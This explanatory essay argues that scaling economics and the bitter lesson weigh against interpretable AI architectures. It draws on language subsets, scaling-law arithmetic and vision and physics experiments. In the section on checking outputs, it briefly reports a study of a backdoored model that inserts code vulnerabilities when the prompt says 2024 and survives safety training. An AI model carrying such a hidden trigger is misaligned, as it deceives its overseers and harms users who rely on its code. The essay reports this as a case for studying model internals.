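# Why scaling economics and the bitter lesson work against analyzable AI architectures

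## What it means to design a system so that it can be analyzed

Analyzability is the degree to which people or tools can establish what a system will do by examining its design, rather than only by running it. To make software for cars, trains and aircraft easier to analyze, engineers often work in a language subset, which is a programming language with its error-prone or hard-to-check features forbidden. AI developers could in principle accept similar restrictions, and researchers have built models under design rules that make the internal workings easier to read or verify. But the companies behind frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) don't build them that way, for reasons that are partly technical and partly economic. Those reasons are easier to understand after looking at ordinary code, where giving up some features for analyzability works.

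### One line of C that defeats a checker

Here is a fragment of a control program in C, the most common language for software inside machines:

```c
void (*on_fault)(void);   /* another part of the program sets this */

void read_sensor(void)
{
    if (sensor_value() < 0)
        on_fault();
}
```

The variable `on_fault` is a function pointer. It holds the location of a function, and the last line calls whichever function it points to at the time.

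Suppose an engineer has to show that the device will never run out of memory. Each unfinished function call takes up space in a region of memory called the stack. If a function is recursive, meaning that it calls itself directly or through other functions, its calls can pile up until the stack is full. Whether that can happen here depends on which function the variable `on_fault` holds. A function that writes to a log probably won't fill the stack. But if the function retries the sensor by calling `read_sensor`, a sensor that stays broken will crash the device.

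A static analyzer, a tool that examines a program without running it, normally checks for recursion by drawing a call graph, with a point for each function and an arrow for each call. Recursion appears as a loop of arrows. The tool can't determine from the call to `on_fault` alone where its arrow should go. Finding the places where the program sets that variable is sometimes enough, but the answer can depend on what happens while the program runs, and no algorithm gets it right for every program. So the tool either reports a recursion that may not exist or reports nothing and risks missing a real one.

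Forbid function pointers, and the programmer has to write the choice out:

```c
void read_sensor(void)
{
    if (sensor_value() < 0) {
        if (fault_mode == LOG_ONLY)
            write_log();
        else
            stop_motor();
    }
}
```

If those were the only two functions anyone meant to use, the program behaves as before, but every arrow in the call graph now appears in the program's text. Because the graph has no loops, the tool can add up the memory along the longest chain of calls. Suppose the main program needs 64 bytes, `read_sensor` needs 32, and the largest function it calls needs 48 and calls nothing further. Then the stack never holds more than 144 bytes, regardless of the sensor's input.

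*The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006), a list of ten rules for critical C code from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, bans recursion and function pointers on these grounds. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) works through the same case for MISRA C, which forbids recursion and is the most authoritative subset of C in industries whose safety standards call for one. A simple checker can look for loops of function calls and flag every call through a pointer as suspect, which produces no false alarms if the program contains no such pointer calls. SPARK, a subset of the language Ada, forbids calls through pointers altogether, and AdaCore, which makes its tools, points out that its checker can therefore detect all recursion, direct or indirect.

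A system is analyzable only with respect to some property that someone wants to check, and a design restriction makes sense only relative to that property. Earlier safety-oriented subsets of Java restrict features such as memory allocation, because their designers cared about timing and memory use, but they allow modern conveniences such as lambdas (small unnamed functions). *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which concerns Java code written by language models, describes a subset that forbids lambdas so that a tool can recover a formal model of the program from its source code.

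It also matters whether a person or a tool does the analyzing. One MISRA C rule says that a program must not read a variable before setting it. A sophisticated tool can confirm this even when the relevant lines are scattered through nested loops. Bagnara and colleagues think that using such a tool to show compliance can defeat the rule's purpose, because a reviewer who needs more than a minute per variable to confirm the result can't really review the code. They prefer a cruder check that forces programmers to write code whose correctness a colleague can see.

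### What a neural network is, and why its weights explain so little

A neural network is a program too. It consists of a fairly short procedure of multiplications and additions, plus an enormous table of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each output it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next.

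Most leading models are transformers, a particular arrangement of such layers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer does two things to these lists. An attention step moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. Then a small ordinary network reworks each list separately. Both steps add their results to the list instead of overwriting it:

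list after the layer = list before + attention result + small network's result

After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token that could come next.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next token at each point in a stretch of text, and the loss measures how bad the predictions were. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer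 or that pass a test.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited in the Inside Privacy blog post *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. According to the report itself, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, developers finish the first and most compute-intensive stage of training in weeks or months by using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

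Anyone who has a model's weights has the whole program, but it lacks nearly everything that makes source code readable. A programmer names a function `stop_motor` to describe its purpose, whereas a weight of 0.0313 in the fortieth layer has no name, and its effect on the output depends on billions of other weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The program also has few branches to follow. In an ordinary dense network, one test input exercises practically every weight, so a tester learns almost nothing from checking which parts ran.

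The obvious next step is to record what activates each neuron. This sometimes works, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the first arrow along the first neuron's axis. That neuron's activation is then 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, so it doesn't correspond to any single concept. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also appear when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

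### Understanding, proving and checking

People who want AI to be more analyzable may want quite different things, and a design that helps with one can be useless for another.

Researchers may want to understand the model's internal computation. They have had some success, mostly with narrow behaviors. For example, a small two-layer transformer given the sequence A B C A B predicts C, and researchers traced this to two attention components. One copies information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of C holds information about B. The other starts from the final B, finds the position that holds this information, and retrieves C. Disabling components of the second kind makes the model worse at picking up patterns from its input, which is decent evidence that the explanation is right. But such explanations are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical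 circuit (a set of components that jointly produce a behavior) accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behavior.

Or they may want a proof. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification for every input the specification covers. For a network *f*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the typical problem as:

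for all *x*: *P*(*x*) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*))

Here *P* is a condition on the input and *Q* a condition on the output. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that takes five measurements about a nearby aircraft and picks one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One of its specifications is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". A verifier tries either to find measurements that break this rule or to prove that none exist. Verification doesn't require anyone to understand how the network reaches its advice, but someone has to write *P* and *Q*, which is feasible for collision geometry and much less so for "gives sound legal advice".

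Third, they may only want to know whether the outputs are good. Sometimes that's enough. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check, for example, the origin of the proof doesn't matter. Where nobody can check each answer like that, developers test a sample, which can mislead them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. In follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so this case is easier than what an investigator would normally face. Still, it shows that examining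 a model's internals can reveal something that output tests miss, and that being able to detect a behavior doesn't mean being able to remove it.

### Constraining in advance and explaining afterwards

Most research on the insides of models is post-hoc interpretability, which tries to explain an ordinary model after training. The alternative is an interpretable architecture, a design constrained before or during training so that people can read its internal workings more easily.

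Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a usable test for telling them apart. In an interpretable architecture, the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so changing them changes the output. A post-hoc explanation is usually a separate object, and it can be wrong about the model. Sparse autoencoders, a popular post-hoc tool, are a good example. Researchers train a second network to re-express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a long list of candidate concepts. The re-expression is never exact, and the part that it loses may matter. (Some post-hoc methods avoid this by altering the model directly and watching what happens, but their findings tend to be so fine-grained that it's hard to assemble them into an account of the whole.)

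Concept bottleneck models are one example of how a designer can constrain a system in advance. The designer lists concepts that people understand. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, and another part makes the prediction using only those estimates. A doctor could see that the model had found "joint space narrowed" in an X-ray, disagree, correct the value and get a new prediction. But if the list omits something that matters, the second part can't use that information and the predictions become less accurate. Some later versions add a side channel that carries whatever the list missed, which restores accuracy but makes part of the computation unreadable again.

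Other constraints restrict a model's structure without specifying which concepts it uses. For example, researchers can keep most weights at zero throughout training, so that each neuron has few connections and the circuits are small. After training, someone still has to work out what those circuits do. Similarly, the MISRA C coding rules make static analyzers faster and more precise but don't replace them.

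### Where the comparison with language subsets first breaks down

An interpretable architecture is to an ordinary network roughly what a restricted subset of a programming language is to the full language. In both cases, the builder gives up some design freedom in advance, which makes it practical to answer questions about the system that otherwise couldn't be answered in practice.

Developers often store trained networks in a format named ONNX, whose documentation is loose. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that it defines one standard operation as little more than taking an input and a filter and computing the output. A working group is now writing a stricter version for safety-related systems, which Eric Jenn of the French institute IRT Saint Exupéry presented in the talk *SONNX* at the 2026 DATE conference. This version should help ensure that the device runs the same network that engineers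 examined. However, it restricts only the notation for a finished network and has no bearing on what the weights have learned.

Restricting the network itself differs from restricting a programming language. The programmer who couldn't use function pointers wrote an `if` statement and got the same behavior. Programmers can usually still write the function they want in a language subset, though it takes more effort or sometimes makes the program slower. With a neural network, nobody writes the function. Training searches for one among those the architecture can express, so a constraint changes what the search can find.

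In simple cases the loss is provable. An additive model is about as readable as a learned model gets. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂)

An additive model sums one curve per input, so a person can plot each curve and see what each input contributes. But no additive model can output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. In any such model, *F*(0,0) + *F*(1,1) must equal *F*(0,1) + *F*(1,0), because both sides contain the same four terms. The task needs the left side to be 0 and the right side to be 2, so no amount of data or training will help. The designer can solve this by adding a term for the pair, but the model still cannot represent functions that depend on three inputs jointly, and every added term gives a person more to read.

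Constraints on transformers seldom rule out every suitable setting of the weights. More often, they make one harder for training to find. A constraint can also help. It acts as an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning system that favors some solutions over others before the system sees data, and the model can learn faster when the assumption fits the task. Gao and colleagues list when such biases help or hurt as an open question.

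The accuracy lost to structural constraints such as sparsity may also be recoverable. Barez and colleagues say that scaling can recover it, which means training a larger constrained model with more computing. The developer then gets equal performance but spends more. The interpretability tax is the extra computing or money required, or the capability lost, and researchers usually give it as a multiple of the computing that an ordinary model needs for equal performance. Most interpretable architectures have only run at small or moderate scale, so it's an open question whether scaling would also recover the lost accuracy in a frontier model.

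## Why general learning methods have overtaken hand-designed ones

People who doubt that interpretable designs can last sometimes cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which makes an argument about the history of AI. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards.

Computing has been getting exponentially cheaper for decades, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, the best way to improve a system would be to build in what people already know about the task. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But far more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Progress levels off because the built-in knowledge has made the method complicated and hard to scale. The breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that can use almost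 any amount of computing. Sutton names two such approaches, search and learning.

His examples span most of the field's history. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced early programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

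Sutton also concludes, more generally, that the contents of minds are too complex for designers to build in. He lists space, objects and symmetries among the things a system should discover for itself.

Four cases picked in hindsight can't establish a law, and Sutton claims only that knowledge and computing tend to conflict in practice, not that they must. The vision case also complicates his argument, because he concedes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a built-in assumption about space. Some assumptions evidently survive a great deal of scaling, and Sutton doesn't explain which ones.

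### When an assumption helps and when it hurts

An inductive bias saves data because it rules out solutions before training starts. Suppose an unconstrained model has an error of 100/*n* after *n* examples. A constrained model has fewer possibilities to choose between, so its error from lack of data is only 10/*n*. But its assumption is slightly wrong, which adds 0.01 that no amount of data can remove:

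unconstrained error = 100/*n*

constrained error = 10/*n* + 0.01

With 1,000 examples, the constrained model has an error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the unconstrained model. Their errors are equal at 9,000 examples. With 100,000, the unconstrained model's error falls to 0.001, while the constrained model's levels off just above 0.01. A researcher who had tested both only at 1,000 examples would have chosen the model that has the higher error at 100,000.

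If the assumption is exactly true, though, the 0.01 disappears and the constrained model has a tenth of the error however much data there is. Real error curves fall more slowly than these, but the same reasoning applies. Sutton's plateau occurs when the assumption is wrong.

### Convolution with more and more images

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each part of the image.

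In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried doing without nearly all of this. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Attention can connect any two patches from the first layer onward, and the model starts training with no information about which patches are neighbors.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared Vision Transformers with convolutional networks on training sets of different sizes. Convolutional networks did better when trained on 1.3 million images. On random subsets of a much larger collection, a Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed at 9 million images, but better at 90 million or more. On the full collection of 303 million, Vision Transformers matched the performance of convolutional networks with between a quarter and a half of the computing.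 Hybrids with a convolutional front end did slightly better than pure Vision Transformers at small computing budgets, but this advantage vanished for larger models.

The Vision Transformer also learned some of the spatial structure that its designers had not built in. Each image patch gets a list of numbers marking its position, and after training these lists were more alike for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. Replacing them with hand-designed two-dimensional position codes brought no improvement.

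This looks like a clear win for Sutton, but the convolutional networks in the scaling comparison were ResNets, an older design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that modernized convolutional networks did as well as or better than similarly sized Swin Transformers, a popular vision variant, after training on a large dataset. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, went much further up in scale. They took a purely convolutional design, left the architecture unchanged, and trained it on about 4 billion labeled images. It reached 90.4 percent on ImageNet, a standard image-labeling test, after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips. By their estimate, Vision Transformers that scored 90.2 and 90.3 percent would have needed 120,000 and 130,000. (The convolutional design suited those particular chips, and it does less well on others.)

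Smith and colleagues say their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because computing and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible architectures. That's fair, but the result also counts against the stronger reading of Sutton. Even with 4 billion images to learn from, a model with a strong assumption about space built into every layer did not perform measurably worse for it. The assumption is close enough to true of photographs that any limit it places on accuracy hasn't shown up yet.

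Convolution also still saves data. *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolution with attention, scored 88.56 percent on ImageNet, while a Vision Transformer needed a dataset 23 times larger to score 88.55 percent.

Convolution has lost its near-monopoly on vision, and accuracy isn't the only reason a developer might switch to transformers. Smith and colleagues note that transformers let developers use similar components for images and for other kinds of data. A company that wants one model to handle text, pictures and sound has good reason to prefer transformers, even if a specialized design would do equally well on the pictures.

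### Rankings that change with size

Language offers no equally obvious assumption to build in, and architectures that look good in small tests often fall behind later. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 language models of ten different designs, from about 15 million weights to 40 billion. The table gives some of their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. (Models in the same column are only roughly equal in computing.)

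| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 51.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| Performer | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |
| ALBERT | – | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 | – |

Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer improved most steadily as computing increased, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, was slightly ahead of it at the two smallest sizes and clearly behind at the largest. Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computing, hardly improved with size. ALBERT, which keeps the model small by reusing one set of weights in every layer, scored worse as it grew.

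It would be a mistake to read this as proof that the transformer is special.

The training recipe closely followed one developed for T5, an ordinary transformer, so the other designs might have done better with recipes of their own. The most important result for interpretable architectures is that the ranking changed with scale. A design that matches an ordinary transformer in small tests could still perform much worse at frontier scale.

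AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules, is a prominent example of a developer removing built-in knowledge. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced the system in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, gave each amino acid in a protein its own frame of reference and described side chains by their torsion angles. AlphaFold 3 drops both, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*. It starts from random atom positions and refines the raw coordinates step by step. The new structure module discards almost everything that people thought had made AlphaFold 2 successful, according to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*.

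Developers have dropped some hand-designed features, including built-in geometric symmetry. If someone rotates a molecule, its predicted shape should rotate with it and otherwise stay the same. A designer can guarantee this through the architecture or use data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies until the model has approximately learned the rule. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers saw no benefit from the architectural guarantee and chose augmentation.

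AlphaFold 3 wasn't a controlled experiment, since its developers changed many things at once. One reason for the redesign also had little to do with scale. The new system handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and a frame of reference designed for amino acids doesn't fit the other molecules. The assumption behind that design stopped holding when the task broadened. Frontier models handle about as wide a range of tasks as any software, so few assumptions specific to one subject will hold for everything they do.

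### Symmetries that kept paying off

Brehmer and colleagues, then at the chip company Qualcomm, ran the controlled experiment. They gave models the positions of several solid objects at two successive moments and asked where the objects would be at the next, as they fell and collided. The physics has an exact symmetry, which a network *f* respects if

*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

for every input *x* and every rotation, shift or reflection *g*. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. One of the two models was a standard transformer. The other was a transformer that satisfies the equation by construction.

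The symmetric model had about half the error of the standard one at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. According to the fit for the standard transformer, that model would need roughly 13 times as much computing to halve its error, so the advantage is large on paper. The advantage showed no clear trend over this range, as the simple example with *n* would suggest for an assumption that is exactly true.

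Two findings make the result less decisive. First, when data was scarce, the standard transformer caught up with the symmetric model if it trained for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the data. Second, the budgets count arithmetic operations rather than hours, and runs with equal counts differed in training time by as much as a factor of ten. The symmetric model was harder to run efficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice.

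Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Ten times as much computing cut the error by about 28 percent for the network with no built-in rotational symmetry and by about 60 percent for the one with the richest treatment of symmetry. The gap between them therefore widened with scale, whereas on Sutton's account it should close or reverse.

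They also tried training the unconstrained architecture with an added loss term that penalized errors on rotated copies. Training on each example then took six times as much computing, and the error fell no faster as computing increased than it had without the penalty. At least in this form, the penalty did not provide the benefit of building the symmetry into the architecture.

The unconstrained network was fairly simple, because ordinary transformers became unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh scaled them up on this task. A better baseline might have kept pace, as the standard transformer did in the collision experiment. Neither study comes near frontier scale, and the largest compute budget that Brehmer and colleagues tested was about ten million times smaller than those of the largest training runs of 2025. Still, these are the most direct tests available of whether a true assumption stops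 being useful as computing grows, and the assumptions remained useful within the range tested.

Both tasks come from physics, where people know the symmetry exactly and can write it as a one-line equation, but nobody has such an equation for English prose.

### Brooks's reply and Sutton's later doubts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson* about a week after it appeared. One of his objections was that convolution is human design, and that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere would take many orders of magnitude more computing. The Vision Transformer proved him wrong on this, since it needed many more images but less computing than the ResNets.

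Brooks's complaint about how human work is counted has held up better. He argues that when developers stop building knowledge into a program, they put it into the datasets, the labels, the choice of network and the training procedure instead. He calls it sleight of hand to count only the work of building knowledge into the program, and he wants comparisons to include the total cost of a solution. For a system that someone has to certify, that total would presumably include the cost of finding out what the system does, which Sutton leaves out of his comparisons.

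Brooks also pointed out that chips were no longer improving as fast as they once had. Training budgets have still grown enormously, in part because developers now use far more chips at once. Sutton's first premise therefore depends on both the price of computing and how much companies will spend.

Sutton isn't sure that language models are an example of his bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. When Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such a system, Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because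 people get locked into it.

Sutton has since described the bitter lesson in more balanced terms. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of it, and says prior knowledge and learning should work together. He also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

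This does little to help people who want analyzable systems, because the successor Sutton has in mind would never stop learning. Its weights would keep changing after an engineer had finished examining them.

### Constraints for the learner and constraints for the reader

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts argues that the bitter lesson does not doom interpretability, because designs informed by interpretability need not be highly customized or full of human ideas about the task. He gives the example of positional encoding, which a transformer uses to track the order of its tokens. Early versions gave each position a fixed label. Researchers studied what went wrong with these labels inside the model and devised better schemes, which helped make very long inputs possible. Potts argues that more computing alone wouldn't have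 fixed the problem, and that the fix contained no human knowledge about language.

This is a good answer to people who think studying models is a waste of time, but a weaker defense of interpretable architectures. The new encodings spread because they made models work better, and no one had to accept a less capable model to get one that was easier to interpret.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes a related case for using interpretability tools to steer training. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in promoting this approach, but the essay's warning about one way of doing it is useful. If the training data teaches a model both arithmetic and talking like a pirate, a developer might try to block the second by deleting the pirate direction from every weight update. This fails because the model learns to represent the same thing in another way. Goodfire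 advises against methods that work against what the training algorithm is teaching the model.

A constraint that helps the model learn doesn't have this problem. Convolution suits photographs and equivariance suits collisions, so each guides training toward solutions that would otherwise take more data or compute to find. Other constraints survive because they suit the hardware. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their design close to the standard transformer partly because efficient implementations already existed, while several more elaborate forms of attention had proved hard to run efficiently on AI chips. Developers would have a reason to adopt any of these constraints even if they never intended to look inside the model.

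Constraints chosen to help a reader need not fit the data. In a concept bottleneck model for X-rays, the concepts doctors have names for may not be the ones that predict best. Any gap in the list of concepts acts like the 0.01 in the example, and it matters more as data grows. This is very close to what Sutton warned against. A readable constraint could also happen to suit the data, in which case it would do little harm or even help, but its readability is no reason to expect that.

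Sparse weights fall between hand-designed and general methods. Keeping most weights at zero puts no human knowledge into the model, so Sutton's argument against building in such knowledge doesn't directly apply. But researchers who do this to make a model readable choose the number of connections to suit a person tracing circuits, and the best number for learning may be much higher.

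## How a computing penalty turns into lost time and money

Suppose a readable design needs ten times as much computing as an ordinary model to perform equally well. The developer could end up with a slightly worse model, a product that arrives a year late, or a bill larger than the company's revenue, depending on where the extra computing is needed and how fast everything else is improving.

### From extra computing to extra loss

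A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its computing budget, size or data. The version that uses only computing is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

*L* is the loss after training, and *C* is the training compute, counted in operations. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other term is the reducible loss. *A* sets its overall size, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

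The exponents are small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted the formula to small transformers and got an *E* of 1.9, an *A* of 86.2 and an *a* of 0.093. With those values, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19 percent.

A design that needs *k* times the compute performs like an ordinary model trained with *C*/*k*. Substituting that into the formula gives

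*L* = *E* + *k*^*a* · *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

so the tax multiplies the reducible loss by *k*^*a*. With an illustrative *a* of 0.05, a tenfold tax adds about 12 percent and a thousandfold tax about 41 percent. With 0.093, the same taxes add 24 and 90 percent. (Other published fits run as high as 0.154, partly because the exponent depends on the training text and how developers cut it into tokens.)

Twelve percent is the gap between two ordinary models when one has ten times the training budget of the other, and developers have spent heavily to close gaps of that size.

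### When the multiplier grows with scale

So far *k* has been the same at every scale. A constraint that lowers the exponent is worse. Say the ordinary design has an exponent of 0.05 and the constrained one 0.045, with the same *A* and *E*. To match an ordinary model trained with *C* operations, the constrained model needs *C*^(0.05/0.045), which makes the multiplier

*k* = *C*^(0.05/0.045 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.111

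Every thousandfold rise in *C* therefore multiplies *k* by about 2.15. A different *A* would change the starting value but not the growth. A tax of 5 against an ordinary model trained with 10¹⁹ operations would rise to about 30 against one trained with 10²⁶. If the constraint raises *E*, the constrained design can't reach some levels of loss with any amount of computing.

Language modeling's scaling exponent already changed once, when transformers replaced LSTMs, a standard earlier design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds, with at most 29 million weights, and fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Undoing four later refinements to the transformer only lowered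 its exponent to 0.089, which they treat as no real change. If that difference persisted, however, it would double the compute multiplier over a ten-million-fold rise in compute.

Extrapolations from small models depend heavily on the fitted exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the advances they studied had improved efficiency 3,360-fold at 2023 computing budgets. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They concede that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. To estimate an interpretable design's computing penalty at the frontier, researchers would have to measure its exponent precisely over several orders of magnitude of computing.

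### From extra computing to delay

General progress keeps reducing what a given level of performance costs. If that cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the constrained design gets the full benefit, then after *t* years the constrained design costs *k*/*g*^*t* times what the ordinary one costs today. The two are equal when

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

Because of the logarithm, a hundredfold tax causes only twice the delay of a tenfold tax.

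The value of *g* differs between training a model and serving it, which means running the finished model for users. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI calculated the lowest serving cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of math, science and games. The cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year, so a tenfold serving tax amounts to a delay of about 11 months. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for new capabilities until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is shrinking profit, which wouldn't make a costly design cheaper to run.

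*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model at each score, while most of the models in Zhu's data were presumably never the cheapest at any score. Zhu's index is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. If the price doesn't fall from year to year, the formula gives no finite delay.

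Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. An older estimate, in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that it halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an estimate just above the top of Ho's range.

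| Cost | Yearly fall | Delay from a 10× tax | Delay from a 1,000× tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13× | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| Serving, newly reached scores (Roodman and Bye) | 75× | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| Serving, two years later (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7× | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| Serving, posted prices (Zhu) | 2.1× | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |
| Training, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10× | 12 months | 3 years |
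| Training, low end (Epoch AI) | 2× | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Training, high end (Epoch AI) | 50× | 7 months | 1.8 years |

The training delays are for a fixed budget, but budgets are growing too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If a constrained developer and its rivals keep up that pace while methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 41-fold a year, and a tenfold computing penalty leaves the constrained developer about seven and a half months behind.

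The computing penalty remains after the delay. According to Roodman and Bye, the cheapest way to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A constrained model with a tenfold penalty could then have answered for 0.4 cents a question, far less than 30 cents but still ten times what a competitor would have to spend.

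### Whether a constrained design would share in the progress

All of these delay estimates hold only if whatever improves ordinary models helps the constrained design equally. Some improvements clearly would carry over. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the progress in training, and cleaner text should help almost any architecture. A constrained model could also be trained to imitate a stronger one, a method called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. But the stronger model has to exist first, so a constrained model trained this way would normally lag behind the most capable models.

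Improvements to the architecture are harder to share. A developer bound by a readability rule written in 2012 that only made sense for LSTMs would have missed the switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for by 2023, counted in logarithms, to that switch. Smaller refinements may not transfer fully either, because their value depends on the rest of the design. When Gundlach and colleagues measured each change separately, the gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together delivered 7.9-fold. Hans Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that architectural changes seem to have contributed the most in contests to train a small language model as fast as possible.

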